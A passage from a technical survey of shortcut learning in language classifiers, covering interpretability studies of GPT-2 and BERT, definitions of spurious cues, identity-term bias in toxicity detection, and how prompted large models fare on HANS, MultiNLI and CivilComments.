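To find the components responsible, they used *path patching*:

1. Run the model on a positive review that mentions the "bad" actor.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the activations.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. Let the change reach only the output, or only chosen later components.
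4. Measure how far the gap between the scores for the two labels moves.

If the gap moves a lot, that component carries the name's influence. The strongest effects came from one attention head in the last layer and two in the layer before it. The main head paid more attention to the planted names than to random ones, and its output favoured the associated label. Repeating the procedure one step further back led mainly to feed-forward layers, especially the first. These layers process the name before the attention heads read it.

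The researchers then patched only this path into reviews with random names. This reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 points lost with the "bad" actor on positive reviews, and 11.4 of the 16.6 points gained on negative ones. So the path carries more than half, but not all, of the shortcut.

Finally, they disabled the attention heads that pushed most strongly towards a label:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
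| Positive review, original actor | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive review, "bad" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative review, original actor | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative review, "good" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from a misleading actor fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed, so the shortcut was largely separate from how the model judged the rest of the review. Nearly all of the remaining loss was on negative reviews that mention the "good" actor.

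Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding prematurely. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector at the actor's name contains no information about the words that follow. The attention heads take evidence for a label from that vector regardless of the rest of the review. BERT uses the words on both sides at every position, so its shortcuts may not work this way. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that they studied only one kind of cue, and also found that more components took part when the planted names were rarer.

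### Attention heads that serve both the shortcut and the task

Disabling components is much less successful against word overlap. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and searched for smaller networks inside it. Their procedure switches off attention heads while keeping the predictions on ordinary pairs as close as possible to the full model's. They ran it with 12 random seeds for each of two smaller-network sizes.

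With half of the components removed, the smaller networks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. On one type of non-entailed pair, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but failed almost every non-entailed type the researchers focused on.

Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all the smaller networks, whether or not they did well on HANS. Four of these heads connect words that occur in both sentences. All nine were already in use in training just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. This overlap makes it less likely that BERT contains competing sub-networks, one for the shortcut and one for the grammar, which could have allowed the shortcut to be removed.

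The researchers then disabled these attention heads in the full model, replacing each one's output with its average over the training data:

| Disabled | MultiNLI | HANS: subject and object swapped | HANS: prepositional phrase | HANS: clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
| One in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% |
| Three in layers 2 to 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% |
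| One in layer 8 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% |

All of the HANS pairs in the table are non-entailed, so if the three attention heads in layers 2 to 4 served only the shortcut, disabling them should have raised these scores. Instead, accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by only 3 points. Disabling the head in layer 8 raised HANS scores slightly but lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 2 points.

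Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns simple features such as word overlap and later adds attention heads that build on them. This makes sense for sentence pairs where the hypothesis swaps two words from the premise, such as "doctor" and "lawyer". A model has to match each word in the hypothesis with the same word in the premise before it can detect the swap, so the steps that detect overlap are also the first steps towards the right answer.

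With three of these attention heads disabled, the model still accepted 96% of the false hypotheses with swapped subjects and objects, so the heads can't be the only source of its preference for entailment. The pattern also held for RoBERTa and, with some differences, for GPT-2, but the researchers warn against applying it to models with billions of parameters.

### What can a new head repair?

These findings indicate that much of the processing of a cue happens inside the encoder, but a new head may still be able to correct the result, depending on what information reaches the final vector.

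As in the Waterbirds example, a new head cannot help if the encoder passes on only a single number that mixes the two features, here the evidence from the review's wording and the influence of the actor's name. If the final vector also contains the name's influence separately, a new head can subtract it and undo the early decision, though only partially if that separate signal is noisy.

The separate signal also lets a probe distinguish the name's influence from the wording's. A more decodable cue can therefore make a shortcut easier to repair, which may be why debiased models can have both more decodable overlap and better HANS scores. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise note that the increase in decodability is not necessarily harmful. Neither they nor Eshuijs and colleagues report fitting a group-balanced head to the encoders they studied, so it remains unknown how much of either shortcut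 a new head could have corrected.

According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the attention heads that handle grammar come into use later than those that detect overlap. If training ends before then, the final vector may describe the overlap well but contain little about who did what to whom, and a new classification head could not recover that information. This is less of a concern for the MultiNLI negation groups, because new classification heads reach similar worst-group accuracy on encoders from standard training and from Group DRO.

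### Does it help to use all layers?

If useful information is lost before the final vector, a head could also use features from earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this on images in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They joined the features from every layer of a ResNet-50 and fitted a linear classifier to group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then fitted a new head to only the features with the largest weights.

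| Worst-group accuracy | DFR, last layer | DFR, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |
| Skin lesions | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |

The method gained 2.6 points on CelebA and lost 1.9 on Waterbirds. Its gain on skin lesions is within the spread between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, although earlier layers were also available. More came from the early layers when features were selected on unbalanced data, which Hameed and colleagues attribute to strong spurious features in those layers.

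Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and chose the best one using validation data. In a ResNet, the best earlier layer beat retraining the last layer by 16.8 points on digits whose colour is a misleading cue, and by 6.3 points in worst-group accuracy on a variant of CelebA. Vision transformers, which are built much like BERT, gained only 1.1 points on the coloured digits, and their results changed by +1.3 and −0.2 points on two sets of images with added noise.

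Neither study includes text, so it is unknown whether all-layer retraining helps on MultiNLI, CivilComments or HANS. The small gains for vision transformers suggest it would help little. In BERT, reading from earlier layers would not avoid the overlap cue, since attention heads that matter for word matching are in layers 2 to 4. All-layer retraining seems more worth trying for a shortcut like the one in GPT-2, where the actor's name affects the label mainly through attention heads in the last two layers. A classifier that reads from an earlier layer would bypass those heads, but it would work only if the model had gathered the evidence from the rest of the review by that layer.

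## Should a model ignore negation words, word overlap and identity terms?

A bird classifier can safely ignore the background, because a waterbird in a forest is still a waterbird, but text cues often affect the correct answer. Deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes its meaning, so a model that ignored negation would misjudge many sentence pairs. A model should interpret "not" in the context of the whole pair instead of treating it as proof of contradiction. It is harder to decide whether a model should ignore word overlap and identity terms.

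Researchers call all of these cues spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found four main objections to a correlation: it does not generalise to new data (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it is harmful (28%), or a human would not use it (18%). Some papers raised several objections, and only 12 used a causal definition. Negation is relevant to inference and humans use it, but its strong link with contradiction in MultiNLI comes from crowdworkers' habits and may not hold elsewhere. A link between identity terms and toxicity may well hold on other forums, but a model that relies on it could still harm people.

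### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues separate irrelevant cues from useful ones with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let x_i be the cue, x_{−i} the rest of the text and y the label. Y(·) is the label that the text would have after a change to the cue. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the cue changes the label:

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y\ \big|\ X_i=x_i,\,X_{-i}=x_{-i},\,Y=y\big)$$

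The *probability of sufficiency* concerns texts that lack the cue and have a different label. It is the chance that adding the cue produces the label y:

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y\ \big|\ X_i\neq x_i,\,X_{-i}=x_{-i},\,Y\neq y\big)$$

Averaging over contexts gives one value of each for a cue.

The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Replacing "not" with "soon" or "also" removes the contradiction, while "never" keeps it. If nine in ten plausible replacements remove it, the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.9. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns hypotheses that lack "not" and do not contradict the premise. Adding "not" to "The differential will grow" turns an entailment into a contradiction, but adding it to "The differential will surprise investors" leaves the pair neutral. If adding "not"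 makes half of these hypotheses contradict the premise, PS is 0.5, so with a PN of 0.9, negation is *necessary but not sufficient* for contradiction.

A director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a review's sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name, so PN is 0. Putting Spielberg's name into a bad review does not make it a good one, so PS is also 0. But a name can sometimes matter, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the film title determines the sentiment. A negation word can also be irrelevant. If the premise is "The woman was happy", the hypothesis that she angrily remarked "This will not work!" contradicts it with or without the "not".

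To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked each cue, filled the gap with RoBERTa and relabelled the results by hand. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. They used only 20 examples, which is too few to rank negation above overlap but enough to show that both have a higher PN than the exclamation marks.

The estimated probability of necessity (PN) for word overlap depends heavily on how one removes the overlap. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral, but changing "the actor" to "an actor" does not. Random replacements usually change the meaning, so the estimate is high. With paraphrases only, the label would stay the same and PN would be close to zero. The case for calling overlap necessary is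 therefore weaker than for negation, although a model still has to compare the words of the two sentences.

### Balanced data and equal accuracy

Joshi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI with one irrelevant cue and one necessary cue. The irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to 25% of the hypotheses, and they made 90% of those pairs neutral. The necessary cue was word overlap, which they counted as high above 80% and low below 20%.

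In the first experiment, the three labels were equally common within each group, and models trained on one group were tested on both. When the groups were defined by "!!", accuracy was about the same on both. When they were defined by word overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data.

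Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. At high overlap, a model may need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week". At low overlap, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. This difference is also relevant to the reverse word-overlap bias, the tendency to miss entailments that share few words with the premise. These models could not have learned a link between low overlap and non-entailment, so their errors probably come from the difficulty or unfamiliarity of the pairs.

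The comparison is somewhat uneven. Pairs with and without "!!" are otherwise alike, while high- and low-overlap pairs differ in content, and the model saw no low-overlap pairs in training. Group DRO and DFR use examples from every group. Still, the result shows that a gap between groups does not necessarily mean the model is using a shortcut.

### Projecting the cue out

The second experiment used *iterative null-space projection* (INLP) to remove each cue from the encoder's vector. INLP repeatedly finds a direction that predicts the cue and projects it out, until a linear classifier can no longer predict the cue. The method of Holstege and colleagues works similarly, but it keeps directions that predict the label better than they predict the cue.

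Joshi and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on data in which the cue and the label were independent. Projecting out "!!" then had little effect on task accuracy. Word overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds of projection, and by then accuracy had dropped sharply on non-entailed high-overlap pairs and less on average. They argue that a necessary cue forms *composite features* with other words, such as "not good", and that deleting the cue deletes these too.

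Some of the damage may simply come from removing so many dimensions. Each round removes roughly one of the vector's 1,024, so 300 rounds remove a lot besides overlap. The negation results are also less clear-cut, because accuracy stayed much higher than in the overlap experiment before it suddenly fell, even though negation had the higher estimated PN.

### Why debiased models still encode the cue

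Composite features could also explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found the overlap cue in debiased models. To interpret "not good" correctly, a model has to represent the "not", so a probe can find it there even if the word alone no longer predicts the label. A model doesn't need to represent an irrelevant cue, so that cue should fade once it stops predicting the label.

Joshi and colleagues tested this by measuring compression, which is higher when a probe learns to detect the cue from fewer examples. In the table, *subsampling* means training on a subset in which the cue does not predict the label.

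| Compression | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Subsampling and Group DRO make "!!" much harder to decode but leave negation and overlap at least as easy to decode as before. The explanation does not predict that the other two methods barely affect "!!", or account for overlap often becoming easier to decode. "!!" has the highest compression in every row, so high compression does not mean that the task needs the cue. The informative measure is the change in compression when the correlation goes away.

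An artificial task isolates that change. Small networks read sequences of ten numbers and had to report whether the first two matched. In one version, a 2 anywhere in the sequence was irrelevant. In the other, it reversed the correct answer. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to decode in the first version and stayed easy to decode in the second. (The second version also exposes a flaw in the definitions. Adding a 2 always flips the label there, so by the formula its PS is 1 for both labels, although a 2 alone says nothing about which label is right.)

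### Is every predictive word an artifact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a much stricter standard. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should reveal anything about the label:

$$P(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of labels. They count any departure from this as an artifact, even for "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone.

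They also model how artifacts arise. Suppose there are two labels and a writer starts from unbiased examples, but discards those that pair a certain word with one of the labels with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the word, the other label's share is 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writers does not lower this share. It only makes the bias easier to detect with the test statistic

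$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where p̂ is the label's observed share among n examples with the word and p₀ is the share expected without bias.

For the four MultiNLI negation words combined, p̂ is 0.76, p₀ is 1/3 and n is 14,671, so z is about 110. Gardner and colleagues used a threshold of about 5 for the 28,000 words of SNLI. With 14,671 examples, even a 35.3% share of contradictions would exceed that threshold. On SNLI, the test flags ordinary words such as "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral pair. Models seem to learn these weak links. When a model trained on SNLI was given only a single word, the most strongly flagged words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the least flagged ones, though one-word inputs are very unnatural.

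Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. If the training sentences "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, each word appears equally often in both classes. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from. They leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would work.

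Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Readers fill in what a text leaves unsaid with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. Balancing the data to remove these associations would deprive a model of useful knowledge. The two make an exception for social biases, where they want models to have no default assumptions. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful feature for classifying real reviews, so their standard makes more sense for tests of understanding than for models in use.

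### Uninformative words and invariant predictions

A different standard is *counterfactual invariance*. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as a prediction that stays the same when only an irrelevant attribute changes:

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value z. When the attribute is the name of a cuisine, a sentiment classifier should make the same prediction for every value of z.

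*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that this demand differs from Gardner and colleagues'. The grammar generates short food reviews labeled by sentiment. Suppose 90% of sentences about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" is then informative about the label, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes the label.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose the four endings "is delicious", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" are equally common. Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone predicts the sentiment, yet changing either one reverses it. Every word in this dataset would pass Gardner and colleagues' test, but a model that ignored negation would fail. The example also shows how unrealistic complete balance is, since half of the sentences have to contain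 a negation.

Neither standard explains why researchers worry about "not" but accept "delicious", since the two words behave alike in the grammar. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness works without knowledge of the task. That seems right, but it does not settle cases where people disagree about the task, as they do with toxicity.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

The case for invariance is strongest for neutral mentions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. To fix this, they added a penalty to the training loss J:

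$$L=\sum_x J(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_x |g(x)-g(x')|$$

Here x′ is the comment with another identity term swapped in, g is the model's score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On harmless comments, the average change in predicted toxicity after a swap fell from 14 percentage points to 0.2, and the model still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones as well as before. For identity terms that the penalty had not covered, the change fell only from 9.1 points to 7.6.

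But some swaps should change the prediction. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes the insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Among comments with identity terms, the invariant model missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that a swap would have changed how toxic the comment was in 27 of the 83 and none of the 20. By that judgement, asymmetry explains about a third of the new misses.

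Restricting the penalty to harmless comments did not solve the problem. The average change on toxic comments still fell from 24 points to 3, because the network had learned nearly identical vectors for the different identity terms and used them in all comments, including toxic ones.

Necessity and sufficiency describe the goal better than invariance does. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use the example "I hate women". The word "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. They measured both for six BERT classifiers by rewriting parts of hateful sentences and checking whether the *prediction* changed. Joshi and colleagues' definitions instead concern the correct label. The table compares sufficiency with the share of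 neutral or positive sentences about the same group that each classifier wrongly flagged. The classifiers differ in their training data, labeled in the table by its creators' names, and in whether they learned to detect hate speech or abuse in general.

| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
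| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

High sufficiency almost always comes with false alarms. Necessity depended on the label, and in five of six comparisons it was lower for classifiers trained to detect abuse, which need not target a group.

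The toxicity label in CivilComments resembles abuse in this respect, since 42% of the toxic training comments mention no identity. Comments can therefore be toxic without an identity term, but some would not be toxic if the term were removed. One toxic example from the dataset is "That sounds like something a white person would say." Changing "white person" to "tall person" would remove most of the offence.

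Invariance also constrains how often a model flags different groups of comments, and Veitch and colleagues show that the constraint depends on how the data arose. If the text determines the label, and identity mentions and toxicity are linked only by a common cause, an invariant model must flag comments with and without identity mentions equally often. A perfect classifier would violate this on CivilComments, where comments that mention an identity are toxic about twice as often as the rest. If the label instead shapes the text, as when an author sets out to insult someone, the flagging rates need to match only among comments with the same true label. A perfect classifier meets this second condition, and the condition is also closer to what worst-group accuracy measures.

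Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, go further and argue that the same accusation can do more harm to one group than to another. For instance, calling a Muslim person a terrorist repeats a stereotype, while calling a girl a terrorist does not. They tested ten language models on questions where the right answer depends on the group. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these, and instructions to be unbiased nearly always made the larger models perform worse. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "right" answers express contestable values. Half of the question sets are specific to the United States.

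The difficulty may come from making two judgements at once. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first decide whether the group matters in the situation and then answer. This two-step method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, the score covers only questions where the groups differ, so a model that always treated groups as different could also do well.

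### What a balanced head should learn

DFR retrains the model's final layer on data in which the cue alone does not predict the label. The data then meets Gardner and colleagues' standard for that one feature, but training on it does not force the model to ignore the cue.

Suppose an encoder gives the head three numbers for each sentence pair. The first, n, is −1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and +1 otherwise. The second, m, is +1 if the rest of the hypothesis restates the premise and −1 if it contradicts it. The third is their product, nm, a composite feature. For non-neutral pairs, nm = +1 means entailment and nm = −1 means contradiction. Real encoders compute this product imperfectly, so a head trained on ordinary data also gives weight to n, which usually predicts the correct label. On balanced data, n has no predictive value, and the best head relies on nm alone. Its prediction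 still flips, correctly, when someone adds "not" to the hypothesis.

A linear head cannot multiply n by m, so if the encoder passes on only those two numbers, no linear head gets all four combinations right. Last-layer retraining can therefore stop a model from overusing negation, but it cannot teach the model how negation works in a construction that the encoder has not learned. Learning the construction requires training the encoder on examples of it.

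For CivilComments, a balanced head should give no weight to the mere mention of an identity but should keep the composite features that mark an attack on a group. Group accuracy only partly tests this because it averages over neutral mentions and attacks. Swapping identity terms in neutral sentences is a more direct test.

After balancing the four coarse groups, half of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, but the share still varies by identity. Based on the toxic shares in the test set, about 71% of the comments that mention Black people would be toxic in the balanced data, compared with 34% of those that mention Christians. A head could still learn to treat mentions of Black people as a sign of toxicity and mentions of Christians as a sign of harmlessness. Balancing all 16 groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, removes most of that difference.

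## Do newer and larger language models still take these shortcuts?

Newer models make far fewer of the errors these benchmarks measure, but most of those tested still make some. The evidence on MultiNLI's negation groups comes from fine-tuned encoders. Researchers have tested *prompted* models, which answer from written instructions without further training, mainly on HANS and CivilComments.

### Stronger encoders on MultiNLI

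In the comparison of four encoders by Izmailov and colleagues, a new head raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points for BERT-base but by only 3.6 for DeBERTa-large, the strongest of the four. A model with fewer errors also leaves fewer to correct, which the next table takes into account by converting the results into error rates:

| | Average error | Worst-group error | Ratio | Worst-group errors removed by a new head |
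|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 17.7% | 33.9% | 1.9 | 23% |
| BERT-large | 15.4% | 29.4% | 1.9 | 20% |
| DeBERTa-base | 11.1% | 19.6% | 1.8 | 10% |
| DeBERTa-large | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.9 | 19% |

The worst group's error rate is nearly twice the average for every model. A new head removes about a fifth of that group's errors for three of the four models, and variation of a point or two between runs could explain the exception. DeBERTa-large thus makes fewer errors overall than BERT, but its errors are about as unevenly distributed. Negation may change the prediction mainly when the rest of the pair leaves the prediction uncertain, which happens less often with a better encoder.

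The type of model matters more than its size. Moving from the base to the large version adds 4.5 points of worst-group accuracy for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa, while switching from BERT-base to DeBERTa-base adds 14.3. Similarly, RoBERTa-base did better on HANS than BERT-large in Tu and colleagues' experiments.

### Prompted models on HANS

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models on 3,000 MultiNLI pairs and 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. The table shows accuracy for six of the models, given a plain instruction and no examples. The column for entailed pairs shows average accuracy across the three heuristics.

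| | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 82.6% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 65.2% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 68.8% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 98.2% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
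| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1% | 70.1% | 40.0% | 46.4% | 25.4% |

Over 100 runs, BERT averaged 28%, 5% and 13% on the three non-entailed sets, so GPT-4 was a large improvement, though it still accepted about a quarter of the false subsequences.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger LLaMA2 models rely more on shortcuts unless they write out their reasoning. The table does not support this, since the 70B model matches or beats the 7B model on every non-entailed set. The pattern does appear when the prompt includes three solved MultiNLI examples. The 7B model then scores 75.3% on non-entailed overlap pairs, while the 70B model scores 3.6% because it answers "entailment" to nearly everything. GPT-4 stayed at 99.3%. BERT developed a similar bias toward "entailment" after a few dozen training examples.

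*Chain-of-thought* prompts, which ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the average of the two stayed at about 48%. The model answered "entailment" less often but got no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 80.0% to 94.0% with almost no loss in accuracy on entailed ones, but its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

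*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that a later model, GPT-4o, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS with no examples in its prompt, compared with 84% and 52% for a fine-tuned BERT-base. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MultiNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model reject more hypotheses, which helps on HANS.

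In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models, all before any chat training. The models did poorly on HANS and MultiNLI without examples and much better with even one. Larger models scored higher, but the study reports overall HANS accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a preference for "entailment" from other errors. The researchers also read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in all of them. For models this strong, part of any remaining gap between groups may therefore come from disputed labels.

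### Does added negation mislead prompted models?

No published study seems to report a prompted model's accuracy on MultiNLI's six negation groups. Yuan and colleagues instead added a statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis. The addition should not change the label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

Negation can't explain the whole drop. In another test, Yuan and colleagues inserted phrases such as "and red is red" five times at various places in the pair, and GPT-4's score fell to 67.4%. Strange padding evidently lowers the score even without a negation word. GPT-4 did answer "contradiction" more often in the negation test, so the negation probably had some effect of its own. The negation test is imperfect, though, because one of the added statements, "and history never change", is not clearly true.

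### Prompting, fine-tuning and contamination

Anyone can count how often negation accompanies contradiction in the data used to fine-tune BERT. This is rarely possible for a prompted model, because few developers publish their training data. A model may also have trained on the task even if its prompt contains no examples. For instance, FlanV2, a public collection for teaching models to follow instructions, contains E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations.

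A large model can still learn the overlap shortcut from fine-tuning. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and then on generated pairs chosen so that full overlap always meant entailment. The model has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero. Generated pairs without this selection had no consistent effect on HANS accuracy. Full overlap was more common in them than in MultiNLI, but only slightly more predictive of entailment.

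*Contamination*, the presence of test examples in the training data, could also inflate the scores of prompted models. Madaan and colleagues checked for it by training two models on known text and flagging test examples that shared runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with that text. They found almost no overlap for HANS. Much of MultiNLI did overlap, probably because its premises come from public sources, but removing the flagged examples barely changed the scores.

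This is reassuring for those two models, but it is little evidence about commercial models with undisclosed training data. The method could also miss new sentences built from the public HANS templates, because changing the nouns and verbs breaks up the shared runs of text.

### Prompted models on CivilComments

Marchenko and Somov (2026) ran the most recent test on CivilComments, in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They prompted Gemma 3 12B and measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones, for each of the eight identities. The lowest score was 66.5%, on comments that mention White people. The DistilBERT that Koh and colleagues trained with balanced classes had a balanced accuracy of about 76% on such comments, though on a differently constructed test set. A prompted model has not learned which comments these annotators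 consider toxic, and this may lower its accuracy more than a shortcut does.

Marchenko and Somov then tried to raise the lowest score with 36 other prompts, most of them written by automatic prompt optimisers. The best one gained 1.9 points, which is within the range of chance. Even if none of the 36 were better than the original, the best would still gain 2.7 points on average. The prompts changed how often the model labelled comments toxic, much as moving the decision threshold would, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test. A repeat with GPT-4o-mini also found no gain beyond chance.

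The researchers also tested MultiNLI, but grouped the pairs by genre instead of negation. Two prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on its worst genre, but neither gain carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B.

A small difference between groups is weak evidence of fairness. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reuses the answers of 56 earlier language models to CivilComments questions. One of them, OPT-66B, called comments that mention Black people and comments that mention White people toxic at rates only 0.2 points apart. But its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so it apparently called nearly everything toxic.

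On another toxicity dataset, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports accuracies from 41% to 100% depending on the group a comment targets, and prompting models to reason helped very little. The best toxicity classifier in that study, a RoBERTa model, was 79% accurate. There do not seem to be published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on HANS, the MultiNLI negation groups or the CivilComments groups.

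### What is the head of a model that generates text?

A generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Its output layer computes these scores from one vector h, which the earlier layers produce at the last position of the input. Each token has its own weights w, and its score is the product of w and h. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the choice between them depends on

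$$s_{\text{yes}}-s_{\text{no}}=(w_{\text{yes}}-w_{\text{no}})^{\top}h$$

This is a linear head like the one on BERT, except that nobody fitted it to the task. The encoder is everything that produces h. Changing the instruction in the prompt changes h, even when the comment stays the same.

Last-layer retraining could take several forms in such a model:

- *A new classifier on h* ignores the vocabulary and predicts the label directly. This is the closest match to DFR.
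- *New weights for the answer tokens* could give the same predictions, but they would also change how often the model writes "yes" or "no" in any other text.
- *A constant added to one answer's score* only moves the decision threshold.

Zhang and Pavlick put a three-class head on the last token's vector in Llama-2-7B, but they trained the head together with the rest of the network. Fitting only the head would need more data than with BERT. The vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the group-balanced validation set for MultiNLI has 3,678 pairs, so there would be less than one pair per number, compared with almost five for BERT.

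With chain-of-thought prompting, the vector behind the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has written. The model generates that reasoning with its original output layer, so a new head for the answer could not undo an error in it.

### New classifiers on frozen language models

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested a method close to DFR on two generative models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein froze each model, averaged its vectors over all the tokens of a text, and trained linear classifiers on the averages. The cue agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. At 50%, all four combinations of cue and label are equally common, as in DFR.

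To measure reliance on the cue, Klein compared each text x with an edited version x′ in which only the cue had changed:

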